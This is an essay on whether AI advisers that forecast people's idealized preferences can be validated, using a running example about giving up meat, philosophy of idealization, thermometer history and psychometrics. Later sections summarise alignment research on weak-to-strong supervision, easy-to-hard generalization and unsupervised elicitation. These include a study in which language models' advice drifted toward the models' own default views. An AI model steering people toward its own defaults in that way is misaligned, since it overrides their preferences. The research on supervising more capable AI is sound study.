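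A long course is the obvious way to approximate full information. A counsellor could approximate coherence by helping her reconcile her commitments over several conversations, without adding new facts. Suppose she would say 8 after the course and 2 after the conversations.

| Forecast | By the information theory | By the coherence theory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Exactly right | 6 points too high |
| 2 | 6 points too low | Exactly right |

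A supporter of the information theory can say that the conversations left Maya ignorant of how farmers treat pigs, so her 2 reflects opinions that are consistent but uninformed. A supporter of the coherence theory can reply that advice for Maya should serve what she cares about, and that the course replaced her commitments instead of clarifying them. After a week of slaughterhouse footage, she no longer cared much about her father's table.

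Repeating the experiment with 10,000 people would make the 8 and the 2 more precise but wouldn't bring the two sides closer to agreement, because they already agree about the prediction error and disagree only about the specification error. Few people hold either theory in pure form, but a mixed theory has the same problem, since someone has to decide how far new facts may override old commitments.

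### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

Disputes about instruments are usually easier to settle, because what an instrument measures doesn't depend on the instrument. David Enoch makes this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch and its batteries. But subjectivists hold that a person's desires are what make things good for them, so there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to track.

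As Sobel explains, Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. If they stick to actual desires, they stay true to their basic idea but get hopeless verdicts, such as that the man with the glass of bleach should drink it. If they idealize the desires, the verdicts improve, but the only good reason for idealizing assumes that a person's good is independent of their desires. Enoch doesn't think better verdicts alone justify idealizing, because philosophers could rig many different theories to deliver them.

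Enoch also considers the reply that people ordinarily try to learn more about an option before deciding whether it is good for them. He answers that they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to find out. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists, including Railton, present their theories as proposals of this kind.

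Sobel's own defence starts with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between tastes, vary the order, and make sure they were equally hungry each time. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour should win to take these precautions, which just ensure that the person is reacting to the ice cream rather than to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. Sobel argues that information similarly ensures that a person desires the option as it really is, not as they falsely imagine it. What an option would be like is an ordinary fact, so the idealization can be accurate or inaccurate about it.

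If Sobel is right, researchers can measure part of a procedure's quality without knowing anyone's ideal answer. Maya could predict how much she would enjoy a month without meat, what it would cost and how her father would take it, then live that month and compare her predictions with what happened. A course that improves such predictions is better by Sobel's standard, whatever people end up wanting.

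This covers only some of what matters. Sobel argued earlier that nobody could get an accurate impression of every option, since a person who has experienced many first kisses can't experience another one as a first kiss. Maya also can't check her understanding of a pig's life by living it. Even if she knew exactly what each option is like, she still wouldn't know how much the pig should count compared with her father.

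Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. The philosopher Dale Dorsey holds that subjectivism does require idealization, but not the kind most subjectivists propose. So even a researcher who sides against Enoch would still have to choose between kinds of idealization.

### Where a procedure could get its authority

Researchers could try to justify a procedure by appealing to something independent of Maya's attitudes, to her current attitudes, or to the attitudes she would have under better conditions. All three approaches have problems.

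Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on Maya's attitudes. Someone who knew everything would have no reason to postpone a decision to learn more. But a mind that could hold every relevant fact about farming, nutrition and the inner lives of pigs would be very unlike Maya's, and it isn't obvious why she should defer to its wishes. Few people would decide how to treat a dog by asking what it would want if it were far more intelligent. The order in which Maya learned the facts might also affect what she ended up valuing.

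Facts also don't settle conflicts between values, so theorists often add requirements such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm. Each added requirement is itself a value judgment. For example, an animal activist might ask why calm people are better judges of slaughterhouses than angry people.

Letting Maya choose the procedure respects her authority over her own life. Researchers could describe the course, the conversations and a month on a farm, and use whichever she picked. Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent machine includes a similar idea. In the passage that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, people's wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

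However, Maya may be as torn about procedures as she is about meat. Her choice might depend on the weather or on whom she last spoke to, which researchers could check by asking her again on other days. Even if her choice were steady, relying on it would give her opinions about procedures priority over all her other opinions, and it is unclear why they deserve it. If she learned that the course would make her indifferent to eating at her father's table, she might reasonably distrust the course. Some people would also choose badly. For example, a man who never wants to hear his opinions criticized would pick a procedure that protects them.

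To avoid such mistakes, researchers might ask which procedure Maya would choose if she were ideally placed to choose one. But the answer depends on what "ideally placed" means, which is the original question. They could require only that people who have gone through a procedure would recommend it, but that test is far too weak, because the egoist novel and effective brainwashing would both pass. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. If ten simulated Mayas review every step of her reflection, a hundred could review the ten, and no number is obviously enough.

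### Experts as the standard

Expert agreement seems to offer a way around this problem, because a well-informed Maya might agree with specialists where they agree with each other. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such a standard in *From Delegates to Trustees* to test four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each.

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. The models voted on policies for each voter in two ways. As a "delegate", a model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated from 0 to 100 how good a yes or no vote would be for the person at different times, and a formula combined these estimates into a vote. Five of the policies, such as keeping fluoride in the water supply, had a fairly stable expert consensus behind them. Ten others were contested. The researchers also recorded each model's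 default, meaning its vote on a policy when they mentioned no voter.

When the formula gave heavy weight to the long term, trustee votes agreed with the experts more often than delegate votes did in three of the four models. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording. In all four models, trustee votes on contested policies moved towards the model's own default. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% in Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% in GPT-4o. Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees are better informed but more biased.

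But every model's default already matched the experts on all five consensus policies. Any movement towards the experts was therefore also movement towards the default, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish better judgment from bias. Two of the policies illustrate this (figures are averages across the four models).

| Policy, to reduce the impact on the environment | Classification | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
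|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict carbon emissions | Expert consensus | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| People should eat less meat | Contested | 65% | 96% |

The two changes are very similar. The one on carbon emissions counts as an improvement and the one on meat counts as bias only because Fulay and colleagues classified the policies differently. A better test would use questions on which a model's default contradicts the experts, and check whether its trustee votes match the default or the experts.

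The classification matters most for people whose views differ from the model's. Agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% to 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic profiles. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could ask the voters which votes they would endorse, because the voters were imaginary.

Using experts as the standard also assumes that their agreement covers the whole question. Scientists can establish that vaccines are safe, but whether schools should require them also depends on how much parents' freedom matters. A parent could accept all the science and still oppose the requirement. Nutritionists can tell Maya what lamb does to her arteries, but nobody is an expert on how much her father's stew should matter to her.

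The formula also contains a theory of idealization. In one version, the model rates each option for six five-year periods, and each period counts α times as much as the one before. Suppose that keeping meat in her diet would be worth 70 to Maya in the first period, while her father is alive, and 50 in each of the other five. Giving it up would be worth 50 in the first period and 60 in each of the others. Giving it up scores higher if α = 1 (350 to 320), but keeping it scores higher if α = 0.5 (about 118 to 108). The facts are the same in both calculations, and expert knowledge about nutrition or farming wouldn't tell her which α to use.

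### Claims about a named procedure

The circularity argument doesn't apply to researchers who make no claim about ideal answers. They could report only that their adviser forecasts what people say after a particular two-week course, and that 80% of its forecasts are within 1.5 points. Even someone who thinks the course is propaganda can accept that. This is conditional validation, because it supports the adviser's recommendations only if the course is a good procedure.

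It is the most defensible reply to the argument, and it could be useful to Maya. If a well-tested adviser forecasts that she would say 8 after the course and 2 after the conversations, she learns that the answer depends on how far she is willing to let new facts change her commitments, and she can then think about that directly. She doesn't get the single verdict she asked for, but the tests couldn't have justified one.

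The condition is easy to forget, though. A company might test its adviser on the course and then advertise that it knows what users would want "on reflection". It might also choose the procedure after seeing the results. Suppose a useless adviser has a 20% chance of looking accurate on any one course. If the company tries it on ten courses, and the results are independent, the chance that it looks accurate at least once is

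1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Researchers should therefore announce the procedure in advance, as well as sealing the forecasts.

### Agreement between rival theories

If the course, the conversations and the month on a farm all led people like Maya to about 8, she wouldn't need to know which procedure was best. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning similar people to the three procedures.

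The value of such agreement depends on which procedures researchers include. Three versions of the course might agree because they share the same mistakes, as repeated runs of one model do. Hypnosis might disagree with all of them, and researchers would be right to exclude it, but they would need a theory of what counts as reflection to justify that. Procedures designed by people who enjoy arguing may also all favour conclusions that are easy to argue for.

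The three procedures are most likely to agree on questions where nobody needs an adviser, such as whether to drink bleach. On harder questions they may agree only in part. They might lead to 3, 6 and 8, but all three might still lead people to reject meat from the cruellest farms. An adviser could then tell Maya with some confidence that she would reject that meat under ideal conditions, and leave the rest open.

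### The thermometer comparison

Early makers of thermometers faced a similar circle and still made progress, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU course notes of the same title give the problem in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. This requires a rule that connects them, X = f(Y). But we can't test the rule without already knowing X. The same problem arises if X is Maya's ideal answer and Y is what she says after a course.

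The choice of liquid made a big difference. These thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, which fix the two ends of the scale, but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Theories of idealization show a similar pattern. They all imply that the man should refuse the bleach and that Lonnie should drink clear fluids, and a procedure that got those cases wrong would be useless. Maya's question is somewhere in the middle of the scale.

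In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculated temperature was 40 on his scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed in 1808. Maya's course likewise relies on a disputed theory, in her case about idealization.

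Henri Victor Regnault's results of 1847 came from a test that needed far less theory. Thermometers of the same type had to agree with one another, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another kind read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

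Researchers could also test procedures for comparability. Suppose three teachers each design a course to the same standard of fairness, and three counsellors each hold the conversations. If people like Maya end up at 6.1, 6.3 and 6.0 after the courses but at 1.8, 5.2 and 3.0 after the conversations, the conversations have failed by their own standard. They were supposed to bring out commitments people already had, so the choice of counsellor shouldn't have mattered. This is a partial exception to the fourth premise, because the coherence theory, combined with the claim that these conversations put it into practice, led to an observable prediction that was false. The theory's supporters could blame the counsellors instead, but then they would have to find a better method.

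Passing the test would prove much less. Leaving Maya alone is a perfectly comparable procedure, and reliable hypnosis might be another. The test is also inconclusive if several procedures pass but lead to different answers, or if none passes.

### Mutual correction and its limits

Chang describes a longer process called epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with a method they know is imperfect and use it to find and fix its faults. The NYU notes on his later chapters give the example of his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

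With Maya's question, researchers might start by assuming that facts help. They might then find that people who watch slaughterhouse footage end up two points higher than people who read the same facts in print. They could ask both groups what the footage added, then revise the course along with their idea of what it means to be well informed. After many rounds, the course and the idea might both be much better than at the start.

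They might also depend on where the researchers started. The notes compare epistemic iteration with Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by repeatedly improving a guess:

next x = x − f(x)/f′(x)

For f(x) = x² − 4, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006, while a first guess of −1 leads to −2.5, −2.05 and −2.0006. Both sequences converge quickly, but to different answers. Similarly, researchers who start from the information theory and researchers who start from the coherence theory could refine their methods for decades and still disagree about Maya.

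Regnault had a reason to expect a single answer, because his test relies on the principle that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. Even so, it is much harder to imagine a cup of water with two temperatures than to imagine Maya with two ideal answers, as in Sobel's "too many voices" objection.

The conference paper *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues for another difference, which is that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, can't become standard. Idealized preferences are more like quality of life, because people also disagree about what counts as an improvement in someone's judgment.

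Even Regnault had no final proof. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that he could always have varied another condition, so at some point he needed trained judgement to decide that the agreement was good enough to build on. Physicists can train that judgement on many instruments and experiments, but nobody has had comparable practice with the answers people would give under ideal conditions.

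### Ordinary assumptions and vicious circles

Every measurement relies on some theory, so relying on one isn't a fault in itself. Circularity is a problem when the assumption guarantees the conclusion. If researchers defined the right course as whichever one leads people to the adviser's forecast, the adviser could never fail. The tests of simulated advisers are less circular than that, because Maya can still answer 3 when an adviser forecasts 8.

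Researchers can also check much of what they assume about a procedure, such as whether a course taught people the facts and whether the result depends on who was teaching. But a course could pass all these checks and still leave people no better at judging what is good for them. There is no separate test of whether their judgment has improved, and treating an accurate forecast as such a test would make the reasoning viciously circular.

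The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that, in one important sense, showing by measurement that a quantity can be measured comes before theorizing about it. If that holds here, researchers should test whether the procedures are comparable before arguing about which theory of idealization is correct. If fair versions of every procedure give widely scattered answers, there may be no stable ideal answer for the theories to describe.

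What such a result would mean depends on one's view of a person's good. Realists think that giving up meat either is or isn't good for Maya, whatever any procedure would lead her to say. In their view, some procedures track the truth better than others, even if nobody knows which, and agreement between very different procedures is evidence that they are tracking it. If two procedures lead to incompatible answers, at least one is misleading.

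For subjectivists such as Harsanyi, an answer is correct because the right procedure produces it. On this view, agreement between procedures isn't evidence of some further fact, though it does mean Maya doesn't have to choose between them. If the procedures disagree, and nothing in her attitudes favours one over the others, her question has no answer yet. She then has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to, and an adviser that simply told her "8" would have made that decision for her.

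## From tested steps to full idealization

Suppose everyone now agrees that the right theory is the information theory, and the adviser has passed every test that anyone can run. It predicts what people like Maya say after an hour with a good argument, after a two-week course and after a year of study. Her ideal answer still lies far beyond all of these. The argument for trusting the adviser's forecast anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

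1. The adviser accurately predicts how people's answers change over the steps that researchers can test.
2. Full idealization consists of many more steps of learning and reflection.
3. The further steps resemble the tested ones in whatever makes the adviser accurate.
4. So the adviser accurately predicts where all the steps together would lead.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the same laws of motion will still apply, but nobody knows any comparable laws for how reflection changes a person's values.

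Small errors could also add up. In a test, researchers can give the adviser each person's real answer after one step before it predicts the next. Beyond the tested steps there are no real answers, so the adviser has to build on its own forecasts. Suppose each step adds a typical error of 0.05 points on Maya's scale. After 100 steps, the total error is typically 0.5 points if the errors are independent (0.05 × √100), but 5 points if they all go in the same direction (0.05 × 100). Later reflection might correct earlier errors, but that again depends on what the untested steps are like.

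### Reversals, routes and galaxy Joe

Further reflection can reverse the effect of earlier reflection. Maya's rating might rise to 6 after a month of reading about pigs, then fall to 3 after two years, once she has worked through the replies and decided that she objects to cruel farms but not to meat. A test that ended after a month would have recorded only the rise, and an adviser trained on it would probably predict a further rise.

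The order of the steps could matter much more over decades than it does in any test. Researchers can try all six orders of three sessions, but ten sessions have 3,628,800 orders. The organisers of a two-week course decide what comes next, but over a lifetime Maya's first steps would influence which ones she took later. If she started with a farmer's memoir, she might visit his farm, make friends there and hear the arguments against eating meat from people who reject them.

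Full idealization would also require abilities that no participant in any test has had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that no human has a concept for and that he can describe only as a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he were improved in the same way. But for now he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become an alien whose values have nothing to do with ordinary Joe's.

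Maya would have the same difficulty with an accurate adviser. If her ideal self wanted something she couldn't understand, she would probably mistake the forecast for a malfunction. She would much more readily believe an inaccurate adviser that predicted an 8 and gave animal suffering as the reason. A language model learns mostly from human writing, so it is likely to predict ideal selves who sound like thoughtful humans, whether or not actual ideal selves would sound that way.

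One way out is to predict only what Maya would want after ten years of study with her ordinary brain. She could understand the reasons she would have then, and the tests would come much closer to those conditions. This seems sensible for anyone who wants usable advice, but it gives up full information as the standard and requires an explanation of why ten years is enough.

### Plotting accuracy against distance

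Researchers can't test the whole extrapolation, but they can test shorter ones:

1. They randomly assign people to follow the same plan of study for an hour, a week or a year.
2. They give the adviser data only from the people who reflected for an hour, and it predicts the answers of those who reflected for a week.
3. They add the data from the week, and it predicts the answers of those who reflected for a year.
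4. They plot its error against how far each forecast went beyond its data.

In an invented version, the adviser learns from one hour of reflection and predicts the answers after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. A thousand hours is about a year of study at 20 hours a week. Its average errors are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 points. Let d be the number of tenfold increases in reflection, so that d = 1 at 10 hours. Here are three curves that fit these errors about equally well:

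- Levelling off: 1.4 − 0.9 × (2/3)^(d − 1)
- Straight line: 0.27 + 0.25d
- Accelerating: 0.52 × 2^((d − 1)/2)

| Hours of reflection | Measured error | Levelling off | Straight line | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 million | – | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | – | 1.4 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

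If each measured error has a standard error of 0.1, the data can't distinguish the curves. A million hours is longer than a human life, and by a billion hours the adviser might be off by 1.4 or 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

With many more participants, researchers could rule out two of these curves, but other curves would still fit the data. Adding 0.02(d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 3) to any curve changes nothing at the three tested distances, because one of the factors is zero at each of them. At a billion hours (d = 9), it adds 0.02 × 8 × 7 × 6, or about 6.7 points. Such a curve looks contrived, but a similar bend could occur if the effect of reflection reversed.

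However far anyone extends the plot, it will never include unlimited reflection. It also can't include galaxy Joe's brain, because thinking for longer with a human memory is different from having a bigger memory.

The test is still worth running, because an adviser can fail it. If its error at 100 hours is already as large as the persistence baseline's, nobody should trust its forecast for a million hours. If the adviser does well, Maya also learns how far she can rely on it. She could ask for its forecast at 1,000 hours, where it is typically off by about a point, and treat anything beyond that as speculation.

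### Easy problems and hard ones

AI developers have a similar problem when they want a model to do tasks that are too hard for people to check. They can train it on easy problems with known answers and hope that it also improves on hard ones, an effect called easy-to-hard generalization. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies disagreed about how well this works. The paper's own experiment is the closest real equivalent of the plot above.

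Kordi and colleagues rated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the others. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. They improved less on more distant levels, and sometimes did worse than with no training.

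Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the length of a question, were mostly poor predictors of which questions were hard for the models. If the same is true of reflection, extending it from a week to a year could be a much larger step for the adviser than it looks to researchers.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier planning problems improved performance on harder ones with nearly every training method. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, the training had almost no effect or made performance worse. By analogy, an adviser might predict well what a person would value after more hours of ordinary study, but fail when the person's way of thinking changes.

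*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the easiest of five levels of problems solved 97.5% of test problems at that level and 32.5% at the hardest. Some of that drop is due to the difficulty of the problems. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level, which is better evidence that training on easy problems limited the first model.

Adding some hard examples to the training helps. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested models that check other models' solutions. On hard problems, the majority answer was right 42.9% of the time. A checker trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one also trained on hard problems raised it to 53.4%. The developers of a simulated adviser can't do this, because they have no examples of fully idealized people to add.

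### Learning from a weaker teacher

In related experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one, which makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for human supervisors of a more capable AI. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small filter to recognise when the weak model is right from its internal activity, and kept only the answers that the filter trusted. They measured success as

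recovery = (score with weak answers − score untrained) / (score with true answers − score untrained)

One model scored 73.8% on general knowledge questions untrained, 80.9% when trained on the filtered answers and 81.2% when trained on the true ones. The filtered answers recovered 7.1 of the 7.4 points gained with the true answers, or 96%. The filter also worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

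AI agents have made fast progress on this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar score, on which 0 is the weak teacher's level and 1 is the level reached with true answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning existing methods, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to new tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. It brought no significant improvement when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

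All of these scores depend on true answers that the researchers hid during training and used for marking afterwards. Without them, Uzunoğlu and colleagues couldn't have calculated the denominator of their fraction, and Kordi and colleagues couldn't have extended their plot to the tenth level. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the general point that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task they can't evaluate. Maya's ideal answer presents this problem because there is no true answer available for marking predictions of it.

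Without a key, a failure can also go unnoticed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 models to test methods that train on easy problems or without labels. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of politicians' statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Another test mixed mathematics problems with claims about what society ought to do. A good method would have assigned high confidence to its answers on the mathematics and low confidence to those on the political claims, but the methods assigned about equal confidence to both. Maya's question is closer to the political claims, so an adviser's confidence about it may be very weak evidence that the adviser is right.

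### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to judge tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a thing a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and that is reflected in their test performance. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. Researchers need to investigate construct validity whenever no single observable outcome is an adequate standard for judging the test.

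In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide which. The scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends. They hardly correlate with career aims or social class, although one would expect them to if the questionnaire measured ambition.

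Researchers could treat Maya's considered view as a construct and work out what should follow if the adviser measures it. The adviser's forecasts should beat the persistence baseline for people who reflect for a long time. They should differ between people who care about different things, and they shouldn't change when someone adds an irrelevant detail to the prompt. If one of these predictions fails, the fault may lie in either of the two measures being compared or in the researchers' idea of the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl explain.

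Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a test can come to replace the standard that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and later trusted the test when it disagreed with teachers. A developer might hope that people will similarly come to trust an adviser over the short courses used to check it. But psychologists came to trust the intelligence test because its scores were related to other things people could observe, and everything observable about Maya's reflection still comes from the part that people can complete.

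This kind of validation takes a lot of work, and psychologists often skip it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Testing by several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a practical way to judge whether agreement between measures is meaningful. They treated reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement shows reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. Rerunning one simulation is near the reliability end, while comparing its forecasts with what people do after a year of study is much closer to the validity end.

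They also required measures of different things to give different results. In data from 1934 that they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently depended more on whether the children liked someone than on how courteous that person was.

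Researchers could apply this to the adviser by having it forecast what 300 people will think about meat and charity after a course, then comparing the forecasts with people's real answers. Suppose its forecasts about meat correlate at 0.3 with people's answers about meat but at 0.7 with its own forecasts about charity, and people's real answers on the two subjects are almost unrelated. Then the adviser is probably applying one general idea of what thoughtful people believe to both questions.

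### Four tests that may count as one

Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the adviser's forecast for Maya is close to her ideal answer, so the odds are 1 to 9. It then passes four tests. A right forecast passes each test 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time, which gives each test a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the tests are independent, researchers can multiply the ratios:

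1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/9 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. But if all four tests share one source of error, a wrong forecast that passes the first test will also pass the other three, so those three add no evidence. The odds are then 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

| How the tests are related | Combined ratio | Probability that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 81 | 90% |
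| Two pairs, each with its own shared source of error | 9 | 50% |
| All share one source of error | 3 | 25% |

Partial dependence is more realistic and can be nearly as damaging. Suppose a wrong forecast that passes the first test has an 80% chance of passing each of the others, while a right one has a 90% chance. Each later test has a ratio of only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.125³, or about 4.3, and the probability that the forecast is right is 32%.

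Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same mistake in research on AI safety, where ten papers that seem to support one conclusion may all depend on one assumption. They trace such dependence to the AI systems used, the human reviewers and the research methods. All three could affect tests of simulated advisers:

- Training data. If a model has learned that educated people worry about farm animals, this may influence its forecasts, the briefings it helps to write and the grades it gives to people's reasons.
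- Researchers' own values. The same few people may choose the readings, pick the discussion leaders and decide which changes count as improvements.
- Shared methods. Every test may rely on reading and talking, and none on direct experience.

Before running the tests, researchers should therefore list what each one assumes, and count tests with the same weak point as roughly one piece of evidence. Better still, they can design a test without a weak point they suspect the others share. Cattle farmers could write one of the courses, or a model trained on different text could write the briefings. If the adviser still does well, its earlier successes are stronger evidence.

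However, researchers can't remove one shared source of error, because every test stops at what a human being can learn and think in a limited time. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 10 are right about the ideal answer and 80 are wrong in ways that the tests can detect. The last 10 are accurate for the first 1,000 hours of reflection and go wrong only after that, so they pass as often as the right ones. The numbers expected to pass four independent tests are:

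- right forecasts: 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6
- forecasts that go wrong only beyond 1,000 hours: 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6
- other wrong forecasts: 80 × 0.3⁴ = 0.6

Of the forecasts that pass, 48% are right. A hundred more tests of the same kind would remove almost all of the last group but could not raise that share above 50%. To raise it further, researchers would need a reason to think that reflection works much the same way beyond the tested range as within it.
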